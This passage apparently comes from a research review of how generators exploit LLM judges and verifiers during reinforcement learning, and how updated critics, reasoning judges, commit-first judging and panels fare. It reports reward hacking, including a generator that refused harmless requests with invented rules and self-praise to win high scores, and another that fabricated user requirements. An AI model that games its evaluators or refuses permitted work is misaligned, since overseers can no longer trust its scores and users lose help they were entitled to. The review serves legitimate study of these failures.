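| xVerify-0.5B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Larger verifiers were usually harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted many more trick answers than xVerify, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. xVerify is designed to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick answer more chances to mislead the verifier. They also trained a generator against a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

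Tests with trick answers poorly predicted which verifiers would be exploited in training. After verifier training, the small model accepted gibberish half as often as before, yet the generator still exploited it with gibberish. The off-the-shelf version accepted empty symbols almost as often as the trained one, but no generator exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generators were too weak to find its flaws. Alternatively, the generators may rarely have produced the answers that trigger those flaws, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

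The capability gap matters little when the verifier has the answer key, because it doesn't need to solve the problem. A more capable verifier often helps, and Raychev and colleagues likewise found that the judge's size mattered most when they trained generators on its preferences between stories.

### Training the verifier on the generator's tricks

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the verifier alongside the generator, because training changes the answers the verifier receives.

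An early experiment of this kind at OpenAI built on the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large generator (the prover) and a smaller verifier, both from the GPT-4 family, on school mathematics problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* describes the verifier as "much weaker" than the prover. The researchers used it partly as a stand-in for people who may one day have to check the work of more capable models. Training alternated between two steps:

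1. The verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against the new verifier in one of two randomly assigned roles. A "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" one should write wrong solutions that it accepts.

A prover earns more for any solution that fits its assigned role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The helpful prover therefore gains nothing by passing off a wrong answer as right, because its answers are checked against the answer key. Only the sneaky prover is trained to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round trains the verifier on the wrong solutions it produces.

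Kirchner and colleagues also analysed an idealized game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They proved that this game has an equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and no prover can make the verifier accept a wrong one. Real language models don't satisfy the game's assumptions, and training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists.

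In the experiment, the verifier became harder to fool with each round, including by attacks unlike those in its training. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people working under time pressure caught fewer of them. The same people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to reach the right answer, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

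### Critics that look for new mistakes

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared critics updated during training with fixed ones. Their critic reads the generator's output and names one specific, probable error, such as a false statement in a biography or a program's failure on a particular test. An external validator, rather than the critic, then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic gets the reward; otherwise, the generator does. The generator and critic start from the same model, so there is no capability gap between them at the start of training.

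With Qwen3-4B writing eight-sentence biographies, the two kinds of critic gave these results:

| Training | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training against the fixed critic produced slightly more accurate biographies, but only because the generator learned to state fewer facts, which Wu and colleagues count as evasion. Whether these biographies are worse depends on how much a reader would mind one more false statement in exchange for nearly four more true ones.

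The critics' performance is better evidence for updating. In the biography experiments, the share of the fixed critic's accusations that were unfounded soon rose to about 81%. Almost the same share of facts in the finished biographies were true, so by then the critic was doing little better than accusing statements at random. The trained critic's share of unfounded accusations rose more slowly, to about 60% by round 16.

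On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator solved 91.5% of the problems before training, 92.1% after training with the fixed critic, and 93.3% after training with the trained one. These figures match the paper's scores on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the difference between the critics is only two problems.

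### A frozen critic and a refreshed one

An experiment from October 2026 produced a much larger difference, but with a very different kind of critic. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) used a 105-million-parameter model that refines a whole answer over many steps and turns it into words only at the end. A program can check the finished answer but cannot indicate how to improve an unfinished one. To guide those improvements, the critic estimates the probability that the program will accept the answer once it is finished. The critic is a small value estimator and does not read or judge text as a language-model judge does.

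The task was to reach 24 using four given numbers, and the generator solved 44.0% of held-out problems before training. After each update to the generator, the researchers had it answer a batch of new problems, checked the answers with the program, and adjusted the critic's output layer to fit recent results. The table compares this method with alternatives. The second column gives the correlation, measured before the generator's training began, between the critic's estimates and the true outcomes.

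| Critic | Initial correlation | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer refreshed | 0.93 | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Frozen | 0.93 | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Whole critic refreshed | 0.93 | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Less preparation, output layer refreshed | 0.65 | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Random starting weights, output layer refreshed | 0.43 | 37.9% | 4.1% |

The frozen critic helped at first. Between steps 250 and 1,500, however, its estimates of success rose from about 95% to near certainty, while the true success rate on the same problems fell from 78% to zero. More preparation improved the frozen critic but did not prevent this drop. Updating the critic during training was also not enough if it was poor to begin with, so in this experiment the critic had to be both accurate and current.

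A language-model judge would probably not fail this abruptly, because a generator trained on its scores has to find the judge's mistakes by trial and error. Han and colleagues' training method instead calculates how each small change to the unfinished answer would affect the critic's estimate, then adjusts the generator in the direction that most increases that estimate.

### The ground truth that each update needs

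All of these updates rely on a source of truth outside the critic. Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key for every training problem, both to label solutions for the verifier and to reward the prover. Han and colleagues needed a program that could check any finished answer. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) is closer to the usual language-model judge. It evaluates agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, and during its updates it is rewarded when its verdict matches the result of an executable check.

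*RLAC* requires less of its validator, which has to settle only the one point that the critic raises. The validator checked claims in biographies against Wikipedia and compared the output of programs with that of a reference solution. Its answers still have to be reliable. When the researchers replaced them with random labels, the share of true facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below where it had started. Training an opposing critic for debate, as Kenton and colleagues did, needs no ground truth, but it leaves the judge's weights unchanged.

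Developers who can check every output could use the results as the reward, without needing a critic. Updating a critic during training is more useful when checks are expensive. With Qwen3-8B, *RLAC* reached a slightly higher share of true facts than a method that checked every statement (88.9% compared with 86.7%), using about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. Without any outside check, nothing keeps a critic accurate as it adapts to the generator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the generator and critic may then converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

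## Critics that reason before they judge

Writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict strengthens a critic without adding parameters, so it might help a small critic keep up with a larger generator. Wang's experiments did not test this because the judges had to answer immediately. Two experiments from 2026 trained generators against judges that reasoned first and judges that did not. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that only reasoning judges produced generators that kept scoring highly under the gold standard. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges usually produced worse generators than non-reasoning judges did.

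### A gold standard that trains its own judges

Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, Liu and colleagues used a large model instead of people as their gold standard. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9 on how well they followed a user's instruction. The instructions came from Tulu 3, a broad public collection for training chat models. They then used about 164,000 scored answers to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

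Judges without reasoning learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, went through two stages:

1. The judge learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a method called distillation.
2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for scores close to the gold judge's.

The reward in the second stage was

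reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

so a judge that gave 4 where the gold judge gave 7 earned 0.89. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly. The share of malformed outputs fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

The generators started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on new instructions for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, with the judge's score as the only reward. During training, the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

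### Larger judges delay exploitation

Most generators trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. Every generator's gold score rose at first and then fell steeply, whatever the size of its judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. The team also tried penalizing the generator for moving away from its starting point, but the gold score still fell at all four penalty strengths tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

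By contrast, generators trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges had gold scores that kept rising along with the judge's own, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the generators' gold scores peaked higher than those of generators trained against the same model without reasoning, but later declined too.

A small critic that reasons would be a much safer training reward than a non-reasoning critic more than three times its size, if judged by the gold scores alone.

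### A small generator that fools large judges

The strongest of these generators was the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The team inspected more than 100 of its answers and found that the model had stopped following instructions. In every answer, it refused the request, invented a rule against it, and added comments declaring the refusal correct. For example, when asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it said that it was not allowed to write essays.

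The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave high scores. The team had already instructed it to look for answers crafted to win high scores, because they had seen such answers in preliminary runs. Adding warnings about this particular trick did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that had not been part of the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model. On creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the trained Llama model scored 89.6%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4.1 itself and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, the best model in the comparison. The Llama model scored 39.1% on the benchmark's "hard prompts", which include software engineering and mathematics problems and for which the baseline was o3-mini.

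Liu and colleagues trained another Llama generator with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. This generator scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. In its answers, it added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, while the rival answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

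The generator trained from Llama-3.1-8B fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, although both are much more capable and should have been hard to fool if the capability gap determined whether critics can be exploited. The generator only had to find wording that judges accept, not an error too subtle for them to detect, and training on rewards from a 4-billion-parameter judge was enough for it to do so. The generator's existing tendencies may have mattered more than its capability. The models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models.

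The discovery also shows that the rising gold scores had stopped tracking true quality, because a refusal to write a harmless essay is a bad answer. The reasoning judges' generators had exploited them as well, in a way that the gold judge did not detect. Those generators may have genuinely improved during the slow early climb, but the gold scores are not enough to show it.

### Copying the gold judge's reasoning

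The team then varied the judges to find out what kept the gold score high. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test and the gold scores of the generators it trained. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Generators' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell steeply |
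| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Worst of the three distilled 8B judges |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but short of the longest reasoning |
| 8B, distilled, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
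| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test is a poor predictor of the outcome. Distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point but reversed the result. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, yet its generators lost their gains. The 14-billion-parameter judge reached the highest agreement of all when the gold judge wrote a rubric for each instruction, but the gold score still fell.

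To vary the length of reasoning, the team set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort and trained a judge on each set of traces. Generators reached high rewards sooner against the low-effort judge than against the medium-effort one, and their gold scores were worse. The team concludes that a judge needs both long reasoning and access to the gold judge's reasoning.

A less encouraging explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge may also learn its blind spots, so the same outputs fool both. A judge trained only on scores has different blind spots, and the gold judge gives low scores to outputs that exploit them. If so, distillation and longer reasoning made the training judge a closer copy of the gold judge without making it harder to exploit. The trick also worked against GPT-4.1, which was not the teacher model for any of the judges. This suggests that some of these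 blind spots are common among language models.

Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without extra training, worked poorly as a reward. The scores it gave rose steadily, while those from the gold judge improved only a little.

### Judges of short stories

Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. Their data came from *LitBench* (2025), which pairs human-written Reddit stories on the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as the better story.

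The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold standard. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The team then used its labels for further pairs of human stories to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Direct judges learned to name the better story without reasoning first. Reasoning judges learned by GRPO, which rewarded them when their final verdict matched the gold standard's but did not check their reasoning.

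The generators were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained by online direct preference optimization (DPO), which works in a loop:

1. The generator writes two stories for the same prompt.
2. The judge compares them twice, with the order reversed the second time.
3. If the two verdicts cancel out, the trainer discards the pair.
4. Otherwise, the trainer makes the preferred story more likely and the other less likely.

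Every ten steps, the generator wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold standard compared stories from different stages and settings, and the team turned the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead to winning 91%.

Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct ones at every size on a fixed test of human-written stories. The table compares the same two kinds of judge when used as training rewards. Each difference is the highest gold rating reached with the direct judge minus the highest reached with the reasoning judge, so a positive number favours the direct judge.

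| Generator | Judge | Direct judge's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The interval excludes zero in five of them. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they leave out the variation that retraining the models would produce. Each setting had one run for each kind of judge.

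Generators trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, finishing an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. In one comparison, where the generator and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the stories rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, but exploitation would make them move in opposite directions like this.

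### Judge size and generator size

With the generator fixed at 4 billion parameters, increasing the judge's size continued to help beyond that point. The highest gold rating was 1,488 with a direct judge of 4 billion parameters, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly, reaching 1,507 with 8 billion parameters and 1,451 with 14 billion. If a critic only needed to match its generator, the gains should have levelled off at 4 billion parameters. The results are otherwise compatible with both accounts.

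The team also fitted a formula to all 16 runs, using each run's average over its five best snapshots. In this fit, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the generator's size is associated with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively. Because the formula has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 runs, it is better for summarizing these runs than for predicting the results of others.

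The best evidence for the gap account comes from the runs that kept the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and varied the generator. The generator had fewer parameters than the judge in two runs, the same number in one and twice as many in one. The 8-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, both well before the two smaller ones. The reasoning judge also did worse relative to the direct judge as the generator grew, going from a 35-point lead with the smallest generator to a 302-point deficit with the largest.

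The gap account predicts both patterns, but there are reasons for caution. A larger model may simply learn faster in each step, whether the changes are good or bad, and the surviving records of KL divergence are too uncertain to correct for this. The largest generator also reached the highest peak of the four before it declined.

When trained against the direct judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter generator peaked at step 450, close to the end of the run, and reached 1,736, the highest gold rating in the experiment. The size gap was the same as with the reasoning judge, so the gap alone cannot explain the early peak in that case. The gap may matter only when the critic has a weakness of the kind these reasoning judges had.

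A related result came from splitting a fixed total of 12 billion parameters between the generator and the judge. With a direct judge, an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse (an average of 1,645 over the five best snapshots, compared with 1,513). With a reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter generator and 8-billion-parameter judge did better (1,488 compared with 1,402).

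### A check with another judge

All of these rankings depend on one gold standard, which was trained on Reddit votes on human stories. Raychev and colleagues therefore used a different model, Qwen3-235B, to compare 80 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a generator trained with a direct judge and the other from a generator trained with a reasoning judge, with both generators at their peak gold rating.

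The story from the direct judge's generator won 42 of the 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). It won 17 of 40 where the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 where they had 14 billion. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% respectively, so the advantage was much smaller, if any, under the second judge. The team calls the check inconclusive. It was small, used different criteria and presented each pair in only one order. The second judge was also another Qwen3 model, and it answered without reasoning.

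The stories themselves are another reason for doubt. When the generator and the direct judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line. A reader who asked for several stories would notice this repetition at once, but the gold standard can't penalize it because it compares one story with another.

### Accuracy on fixed tests and usefulness as a reward

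In both experiments, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how useful it was for training a generator. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a generator against each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy worked better as a reward than the final, more accurate one.

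*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a judge's ordinary accuracy was worse than chance at predicting which of its flaws a generator would exploit, with an AUC of 0.379. Multiplying how often the generator produced a trick by how often the judge accepted it gave a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.974. Accuracy is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it gives one number for each judge and so can't rank the tricks within a run.

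One reason is that the examples in a fixed test differ from those used in training. Raychev and colleagues tested their judges on stories written by people, but in training the judges evaluated stories by a model that was changing in response to their evaluations.

Another reason is that some errors do more harm than others. The mathematics of DPO makes this precise. Let Δ measure how far training has shifted the generator towards the better of two stories and away from the worse. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ), and a mistaken one gives −log σ(−βΔ). Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and β is a setting that controls how strongly the loss responds to Δ. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, then differs between the two cases by

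β∇Δ

The term ∇Δ depends on the two stories, so two judges with the same error rate can push a generator in different directions. A mistake that rewards a reusable trick can affect everything the generator writes later, while a mistake about two similar stories may hardly matter. Judges also differ in how often their two verdicts cancel out, which changes the pairs the generator learns from.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models in general. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad, although some mistakes don't hurt training or even help it. Measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

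### How reasoning can mislead a judge

Another problem is that reasoning judges can reach the right verdict for bad reasons if their training rewards only the verdict. To measure how often this happens, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke experts' written explanations into separate reasons, asked each model for its own reasons, and calculated the share of the experts' reasons that the model had found.

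In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the response that the expert preferred. o3 identified three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other response broke the limit. o3-mini identified none of them, but praised the emoji and credited the response it picked for describing its own advertisements as under 100 characters. A judge that accepts such claims without checking them is vulnerable to the kind of self-praise that Liu's generator learned to write.

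After training on verdicts alone, a Qwen3 judge found fewer of the reasons experts gave. The share fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on general tasks and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of the judge's own reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the team also rewarded the judge for finding the experts' reasons, it found 37.2% of them on general tasks and 25.3% on creative writing.

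The team then trained one generator with each judge. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing test, the generator whose judge had learned the experts' reasons scored 69.1%, and the other generator scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Liu's refusing generator also did very well on Arena-Hard, so a higher score there is weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

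Written reasoning gives trick answers ways to mislead a verifier, and Huang and colleagues suggest another reason why xVerify held up better than their reasoning verifier. Training only on the verdict may teach a direct verifier to ignore surface features. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the xVerify version they tested in training was also twice the size of the reasoning verifier and more accurate.

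The wording of a judge's instructions can have a similar effect. *SLMJury* asked judges to adopt different personalities. When Phi-4-mini was allowed to reason at length, an instruction to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because its reasoning led it to reject right answers. Qwen3-14B had almost no room to reason, and its accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point across six personalities. The two models differ in strength as well as in how much they could reason, and neither was judging a generator that was being trained against it.

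### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of reasoning judges | Copying the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on the verdict |
| Gold standard | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | 32B Qwen3 trained on votes, which answers directly |
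| Judge's task | Mostly scoring one answer | Choosing between two stories |
| Training of generators | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Domain | Broad mix of instructions | Short stories |
| Generators | Llama and Qwen, 4B to 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B |

The most important difference is probably how the reasoning judges were trained, and on this point the results are compatible. When Liu's team trained reasoning judges without distillation, much as Raychev's team did, generators exploited them and the gold scores fell. Neither experiment found that rewarding a judge for correct verdicts is enough to make its reasoning a reliable source of reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* offers an explanation, having found that this kind of training made judges less likely to find the reasons that experts gave.

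Raychev's team tried distillation with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which learned to copy the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B because the gold standard writes no reasoning to copy. The distilled judge was 64.7% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the one trained by GRPO. The team did not use the distilled judge to train generators.

The choice of gold standard could also account for much of the conflict, because in each experiment the judges most like the gold standard came out ahead. Liu's gold judge reasons, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning, while Raychev's gold standard answers directly, and the direct judges usually won. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, suggesting that when stories become unlike those in the training data, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, which the gold standard and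 the direct judges might share. They propose testing this by comparing the gold standard with the model it was fine-tuned from, on both human stories and stories from late in training, but they have not yet done so.

Raychev's generators may have trained too briefly to find a comparable trick. Liu's generators began their steep rise only after 700 steps or more, while Raychev's ratings stop at about 460, although steps in the two methods are not equivalent. The best runs with direct judges also peaked within the last 40 steps or so, and might have declined with longer training. The gold score under Liu's judges without reasoning rose for a while before it fell.

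The domain is a less likely explanation. *LitBench* reported that reasoning made judges of creative writing less accurate, even when they had copied the reasoning from a much stronger model. But on the same kind of stories, Raychev's reasoning judges were more accurate than those that didn't reason, and did worse only when used as rewards. Liu's first refusing generator did best on creative writing.

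The judge's task probably matters little too, because Liu's judges showed the same pattern whether they compared two answers or scored one. How a verdict becomes a reward can matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that judges that write text ranked answers better than ordinary reward models, but lost most of this advantage when the probability of the verdict served as the reward. After a judge has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflects how much better one answer is. This can't explain the conflict, however, because Liu's team calculated rewards from such probabilities and still got high gold scores with reasoning judges, while Raychev's team used only the verdicts.

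## Critics that commit to their own answer first

The reasoning judges in the previous section could see the generator's answer while they reasoned, so it could sway their reasoning. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, published in July 2026, Chenyu Zhou of the Institute of Science Tokyo tested a judge that must write its own answer first and accepts the generator's only if the two match. Zhou also measured how well the errors that fool one judge fool others.

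### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the same model served as generator and judge. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Wang also used.
2. The model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
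3. The trainer pairs accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and uses DPO to make the accepted ones more likely.

A hidden gold-standard check, which neither the judge nor the training used, compared final answers with the correct ones. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model passed 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while its accuracy by the hidden check went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

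Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by turning off the generator's reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer, which made it fail often on problems it could otherwise solve. On a variant of the same test with reasoning allowed, the generator was right 84% of the time, and its pass rate ended only 9 points above its accuracy. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

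When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the pass rate tracked accuracy, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. The wrong answers that passed were tidy, fairly short solutions with faulty arithmetic, much like those in Wang's experiments.

The capability gap does not explain this result well. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it works through them, so the judge had the ability to reject nearly all errors from a generator that was right a fifth of the time, but it evidently didn't use that ability.

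### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the acceptance-rate identity in the first section gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The gap between pass rate and accuracy is at most 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the last term only lowers the total. The observed gap was 74 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, against a limit of 79, and 62 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, against a limit of 68.

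This bound has to hold whenever the two rates come from the same answers, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A testable version uses accuracy before training to predict the maximum gap afterwards, and it fails when training lowers accuracy. One of Wang's generators started at 33% accuracy, which would limit the gap to 67 points. By step 150, its judge accepted almost all of its held-out answers, but only 2% of them were right, a gap of about 98 points.

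Zhou also proposes a risk score that can be calculated before training by multiplying the initial false-positive rate by the generator's error rate. In Wang's first eight pairings, this score tracked the depth of exploitation somewhat better than AUC did (rank correlation of 0.88, versus 0.76 for AUC). In Zhou's data, it separates accurate generators from inaccurate ones but is less useful among the inaccurate ones. Of the four Qwen3 sizes, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest risk score and the second-largest gap.

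### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou then showed the 4-billion-parameter generator's wrong answers to judges that had not been used to train it. The table gives the share of those answers they accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
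| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Larger Qwen judges were harder to fool, but a judge three and a half times the generator's size still accepted three-quarters of the errors. Judges from other model families gave mixed results. Llama was the hardest to fool, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that judges from other families help most, but Gemma was the easiest.

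The exploits transferred modestly to Llama, with a fooled fraction of 0.17 on Wang's scale. Wang's own transfer test gave similar values only for exploits found against his stronger judges. An exploit found against one judge therefore often works on another, but how well it works depends on both judges.

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, but it did hardly better than Llama alone. The 55.2% comes from one run, and the average over three runs was 65%, up from 44%. Much of the panel's weakness was therefore present before training.

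Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

### Why a panel can share a blind spot

Zhou's explanation is that judges who merely read an answer all respond to how plausible it looks. The formal argument makes three assumptions:

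- A single plausibility signal drives all the judges.
- No judge becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises.
- Among answers of equal plausibility, the judges' votes are independent.

Suppose that half of the wrong answers look implausible and each of three judges accepts 10% of them, while the other half look plausible and each judge accepts 90%. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If the judges' errors were independent across all wrong answers, a strict panel, which requires all three to accept, would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of them. If the errors are independent only within each half, the panel accepts (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 0.9³, or 72.9%.

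Zhou proves that the same problem affects majority voting and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the false-positive rate of a panel that uses such a rule. The proof doesn't apply if one member judges by something other than plausibility, for example by solving the problem.

The measurements are consistent with the argument but do not establish it. If the three judges had voted independently at their individual acceptance rates, they would have jointly accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training, whereas the real panel accepted 55%. However, their votes could also be correlated because some errors are harder to spot, even if the judges share no signal for plausibility.

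Panels can disappoint even when nobody trains against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A standard formula converts k judges with an average error correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member was more accurate than the panel.

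In two other comparisons, combining several models' outputs also gave no clear gain over using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), taking the median of several judges' scores was not clearly better than using the most accurate judge on any of seven test sets.

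Stronger judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models were nearly uncorrelated with those of small open models (0.07 on average), so a weaker judge can contribute information that another strong one would not. When voting, an 11-judge panel of both kinds was less accurate than the three leading models on one dataset (91.5% compared with 93.3%) but more accurate on another (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

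### Committing before comparing

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if in doubt. With that instruction, Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of the exploited generator's wrong answers. The commit-first method makes the instruction binding:

1. The judge writes "My answer:" followed by its own answer.
2. It compares this with the generator's answer.
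3. It accepts only if they match.

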